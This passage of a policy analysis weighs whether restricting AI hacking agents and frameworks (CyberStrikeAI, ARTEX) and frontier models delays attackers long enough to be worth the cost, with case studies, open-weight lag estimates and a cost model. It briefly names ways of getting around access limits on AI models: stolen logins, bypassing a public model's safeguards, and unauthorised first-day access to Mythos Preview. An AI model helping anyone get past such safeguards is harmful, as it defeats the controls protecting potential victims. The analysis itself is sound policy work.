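Vetted access could provide much of the benefit to defenders, even those who have no access themselves. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began sending unreviewed bug reports from its models to projects that ask for them. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also started a programme that pairs its models and engineers with security companies to protect critical infrastructure.

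Other benefits do depend on access to the code. A researcher who wants to know why an agent raises false alarms has to modify and rerun it. An organisation that is not allowed to send its data to an outside company needs a framework that works with a model running on its own machines.

If only vetted users had capable agents, four groups would lose most.

- **Small firms** often have networks too unusual for shared repairs to cover and no security staff to complete an application. They could still hire a vetted tester, if they can afford one.
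- **Public bodies** such as town councils and rural water utilities have the same problem with less money. The volunteer project DEF CON Franklin is seeking charitable grants to pay security companies to protect rural water systems, reports Geller (2026), in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*.
- **Students** cannot show the professional record that the higher access tiers require. They need to practise before they have one, and NASim itself began as a student's project.
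- **Researchers in poorer countries** may live where a company does not offer access, or be unable to pay for it. At $18.21 an hour, a $100 grant would buy about five and a half hours of the cheaper ARTEMIS.

Students and researchers would lose the most from a ban on publication because they have the skills to use the code. But they can do much of their work with simulators, old software flaws and small frameworks, and they rarely need an agent that can break into a defended company's network. Small firms and public bodies often lack the staff to run an agent or act on its findings, so paying someone to test and repair their systems would probably help them more than publishing another agent.

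## Whether restrictions last once tools can be copied or rebuilt

Withholding a hacking agent from the public hurts some defenders immediately. The restriction is worthwhile only if it also keeps the agent from attackers for a useful length of time, and attackers can get around it by copying the tool or building another. CyberStrikeAI, a Chinese framework whose original version was public for just over a year, shows how quickly copying can make a withdrawal ineffective.

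### CyberStrikeAI, from release to withdrawal

A developer in China who uses the name Ed1s0nZ posted the first code for CyberStrikeAI on GitHub on 8 November 2025. The framework connects a language model to more than 100 existing security tools and gives the user a dashboard to follow its work. On the GitHub page, the developer told people to use it only on systems they owned or had permission to test.

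The CyberStrikeAI framework had few users at first, according to *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* by Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic. Team Cymru then saw 21 IP addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026, 16 of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. Amazon had already linked one of the 21 to an attacker who was using AI, and Team Cymru found traffic between that address and the firewalls the attacker was targeting.

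The traffic shows that someone with CyberStrikeAI on a server was targeting firewalls. It doesn't show that the framework found a way in, and some of the other servers may have belonged to testers or curious programmers. Team Cymru also thinks the developer has some ties to the Chinese government. The developer had shared the tool with a project run by a firm that reportedly works for Chinese intelligence, and had listed an award from a state vulnerability database, then later deleted the mention. This is weak evidence of ties, since an ambitious independent researcher might have done the same.

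On 30 September the security company ThreatBook announced that it had bought CyberStrikeAI, about seven months after Team Cymru linked the tool to the firewall campaign. By 10 October its GitHub page showed more than 1,300 forks (copies under other users' accounts) and 7,400 stars (bookmarks), according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). In November the security company Kaspersky described attackers who had used CyberStrikeAI against schools or universities in Africa and Latin America, going from scouting a network to controlling all of it.

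ThreatBook discontinued the open version on 26 November, 57 days after announcing the purchase, and removed it from GitHub. It said attackers worldwide were increasingly using such tools, including CyberStrikeAI. It now offers a closed edition with more features to "verified enterprises only", as part of RedAgents, a commercial product it launched on 16 October. The misuse was real, but ThreatBook also had a business reason to end a free version that competed with its own product.

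### What the withdrawal could change

Deleting the original ended official updates and removed the page most people would have found first. It also gave users a reason to distrust the remaining copies. ThreatBook warned that forks might be unsafe, and the backdoored ARTEX package shows the warning was reasonable. This risk probably deters company security teams more than it deters criminals.

The deletion of CyberStrikeAI left existing copies in place. GitHub keeps other users' forks when an owner deletes a public project, and nobody can count the copies on private machines. The Hacker News found independent forks still online four days after the deletion. Without updates, a framework also stays useful longer than most software, because users can connect newer models to an old copy.

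It is too early to count CyberStrikeAI's users since its withdrawal, but ARTEX's author had withdrawn that framework seven weeks earlier. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes ARTEX's author as saying that the attacks ran "entirely counter to my original intent" and reports the author's statement that ARTEX would become closed source. YAC News reports that the FBI later found attackers still using forks and a paid edition.

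Researchers at Intezer measured ARTEX's spread by counting its control panels visible on the internet. Fewer than 10 new panels appeared per week in August, but 900 to 1,300 appeared per week after the original was withdrawn, according to The Hacker News. Of the 8,427 panels counted, 7,596 (90 per cent) first appeared after the withdrawal. Someone posted an English translation on the day of the withdrawal, and by 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks.

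These figures don't show that the withdrawal backfired, because CrowdStrike had published its first report on ARTEX the day before, and the publicity would have attracted users anyway. Half the panels were visible for eight days or less, which suggests that many people were only trying the tool out. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* gives a count of just over 1,400 in early November, at least a tenth of them running alongside other malicious tools. This count is lower than Intezer's, probably because it was a snapshot and Intezer's was a running total. Even so, the figures leave little doubt that ARTEX was still easy to get.

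### The campaign against pirated Cobalt Strike

The effort to stop criminals using Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack simulator they had pirated for years, is the best example of a partial success. In March 2023 its owner, Fortra, obtained an American court order together with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which hospitals share information about threats. The order let them cut off servers running illegal copies. In June 2024 police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency gave hosting companies a list of 690 addresses, and the companies took 593 of them (86 per cent) offline within a week.

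In March 2025 Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies it saw had fallen by 80 per cent in two years, and that a detected copy now stayed online for less than a week on average in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra sells the product and could count only the copies it detected. Attackers who hid their servers better, or who switched to free rivals such as Sliver, would have lowered the count while continuing their attacks. So the number of attacks surely fell by less than 80 per cent, if it fell at all, but attackers had to spend time replacing servers or learning a new tool.

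Fortra and its partners kept removing Cobalt Strike servers for two years, and that persistence probably made much of the difference. By contrast, in March 2026 Microsoft and Europol led a single large action against Tycoon 2FA, a service for stealing login sessions that at its peak accounted for about 62 per cent of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked. They seized more than 300 of its domains, but the operators adapted within weeks, according to the security company Elastic.

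Fortra also had a legal advantage that the developer of an open framework lacks. It had never allowed anyone to pass on its software, so every pirated copy broke copyright law. A developer who publishes code under an open licence gives everyone permission to copy it and generally cannot withdraw that permission from people who follow the terms.

However, the campaign targeted servers in use, and police could try that against open frameworks too, because using one to break into a network is a crime whatever its licence allows. ARTEX panels are easy to recognise, and about 4,200 were online in the last week of Intezer's count. But police would have to separate criminals from the many researchers and authorised testers, and the maker of a fork could change the features that identify it. Police would also have to work much faster, since more new ARTEX panels appeared in an ordinary week that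 autumn than the 2024 operation removed in its week.

### What GitHub allows

In March 2021 GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used e-mail server. Microsoft had released a fix about a week earlier, but attackers were already breaking into tens of thousands of servers. Many security researchers were angry, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub and the site hosted exploits for many other companies' products.

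GitHub asked for comments and that June published new rules that explicitly allow exploits and other dual-use security research. The rules forbid using GitHub in direct support of an unlawful attack that causes technical harm, for example by hosting components that malware downloads. If abuse is very widespread, GitHub may restrict the particular copy involved, usually by requiring a login to view it, and may remove it as a last resort. Owners can appeal.

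These rules mostly permit AI attack frameworks. ARTEX has lawful uses, and an attacker runs it from a private server without needing GitHub during the attack. On 23 November, ten days after the FBI's warning, several people were still distributing it on GitHub. In *I’m not going to remove the repository*, Cox (2026) describes asking them why, and what they thought of requests to take it down.

A stricter policy could have some effect. GitHub can find exact copies automatically, and requiring a login would leave a record for investigators. But translated or rewritten versions are harder to match, and determined users would move to another site, so the policy would mainly slow down casual users, including the beginners who worry the FBI.

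Timing is a harder problem for GitHub than detection. Removing CyberStrikeAI in February 2026 might have kept it from most of its later users, but the only public evidence against it then came from one attacker's server. A site that removed dual-use tools on so little evidence would have to remove much legitimate security software. By November the evidence was much stronger, but removal could achieve much less.

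### How long it takes to rebuild a framework

Even if every copy disappeared, someone could write a replacement. No good direct measurement exists of how long this takes, but a basic framework probably takes days or weeks. Cochise needs only 630 lines of code, and free coding assistants perform nearly as well as specialised frameworks on some tests.

A test by the consulting firm Booz Allen also suggests that an effective framework can be cheap. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm set 18 models to break into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. A cheap framework then closed the gap between the models. If that holds on other networks, restricting the best model protects less than the models' unaided scores suggest, because an attacker can make up some of the difference with inexpensive software.

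This seems to conflict with Lee and Brumley's browser test, in which Mythos Preview was far ahead of the public models. Differences between the tasks may explain why. Breaking into a network often takes many fairly simple steps, and a framework can help a model keep track of them. Writing a browser exploit depends more on solving a few very difficult problems, and keeping track of steps helps less with those.

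A polished product such as ARTEX takes longer to build than a research script, but its users don't have to start from nothing. The Hacker News reports that the security company ReversingLabs examined 184 versions that operators had built from 11 forks. Researchers could better estimate rebuilding time by giving a programmer and a coding assistant only the published description of a withdrawn framework, then measuring how long they take to match the original's score on a practice network.

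### How far open-weight models trail

A capable language model is much harder to replace, because training one takes far more money and expertise. If a company keeps its best model behind identity checks, attackers without access have to wait until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes this wait as time for defenders to prepare.

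AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and it notes that the networks lack active defenders.

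Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compares the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models. Open-weight models lag less in general ability than in cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its earlier estimates of the general lag, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates a recent one for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

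| Estimate | When | Ability compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI | Models released January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

AISI measured the hacking lag in 2025 and again in mid-2026, and it seems to have shrunk between the two measurements. It is unclear whether the lag has changed since then, because Barry used a different test. The lag may have grown for a while after April 2026, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

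Low prices can make open-weight models' practical lag shorter than the measured one. One long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. In *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), Albert Ziegler of XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, argues that cheap models can now "come from behind" if users give them more time. He says such models got lost in long tasks six months earlier. Extra attempts still can't help with a task the model never solves.

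Open-weight models can already do valuable work for attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* overstates its case. A six-month lag before a comparable model arrives is much longer than the 43 days a typical organisation takes to patch a flaw fully in Verizon's data. A lag of 93 days would help much less. Moody's estimates that half of the flaws attackers are known to exploit take 87 days or longer to patch, so many would still be open when the comparable model arrived.

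### What a delay is worth

A simple model helps to compare these delays. Let L be the number of months by which a restriction delays a tool, H the harm it prevents each month, and B the benefit that defenders lose each month because they don't have the tool. The value of the restriction is then

V = L × (H − B).

Suppose, for illustration, that the monthly harm H is $10 million and the monthly defensive benefit B is $4 million. Each month of delay is then worth $6 million, so a delay of six and a half months is worth $39 million and a delay of three months $18 million. A shorter delay reduces the value of the restriction but never makes it negative. If B were larger than H, every month of delay would be a loss, and a longer restriction would be worse.

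But restrictions also have costs that don't depend on how long the restrictions last, such as setting up identity checks, paying for legal advice and turning away researchers who then give up on a project. If these fixed costs come to $12 million, a short delay is no longer worthwhile. The dollar amounts in the table are invented.

| Delay | Example of such a delay | Value before fixed costs | Value after fixed costs |
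|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Longest hacking lag AISI measured for 2025 models | $60 million | $48 million |
| 6.5 months | Middle of Barry's estimate | $39 million | $27 million |
| 4 months | Shortest hacking lag AISI measured in 2026 | $24 million | $12 million |
| 2 months | Break-even point | $12 million | $0 |
| 2 weeks (0.5 months) | A guess for rebuilding a small framework | $3 million | −$9 million |

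Under these assumptions, an expensive licensing system could be worthwhile for a leading model but not for a framework that someone can rewrite in two weeks.

Vetted access shortens the time a restriction needs to break even, because many defenders keep the tool. If they retain three-quarters of its defensive benefit, B falls to $1 million and the restriction breaks even after 40 days instead of 60. But if a quarter of the harm happens anyway because some attackers also get access, H falls to $7.5 million and the break-even point rises to about 55 days.

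A restriction on a model is unlikely to work for longer than the measured lag, and it will fail sooner if attackers find another way around it first. An attacker might steal a login, get past the public version's safeguards, or use a less cautious company's model. Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day, and Anthropic released a public model with safeguards about two months later. Neither event gave everyone the full capability, but each shortened the wait for some people.

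The model holds harm constant from month to month, so it understates the value of a delay that defenders use well. Suppose three months of repairs reduce the harm from $10 million to $8 million a month for a year after the tool arrives. The repairs save $24 million, more than the $18 million that the three-month delay was worth by itself. If defenders repair nothing, attackers may be able to hit the same victims after the delay.

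For a tool that is already public, L is the average delay across people who have a copy and people who don't. If ThreatBook's withdrawal delayed a tenth of CyberStrikeAI's potential users by two months and the rest not at all, the average delay was 0.2 months, which is worth $1.2 million at $6 million a month. Deleting a project costs very little, so even this delay could justify the withdrawal. If an earlier withdrawal in February had delayed half of the potential users by two months, it would have been worth $6 million.
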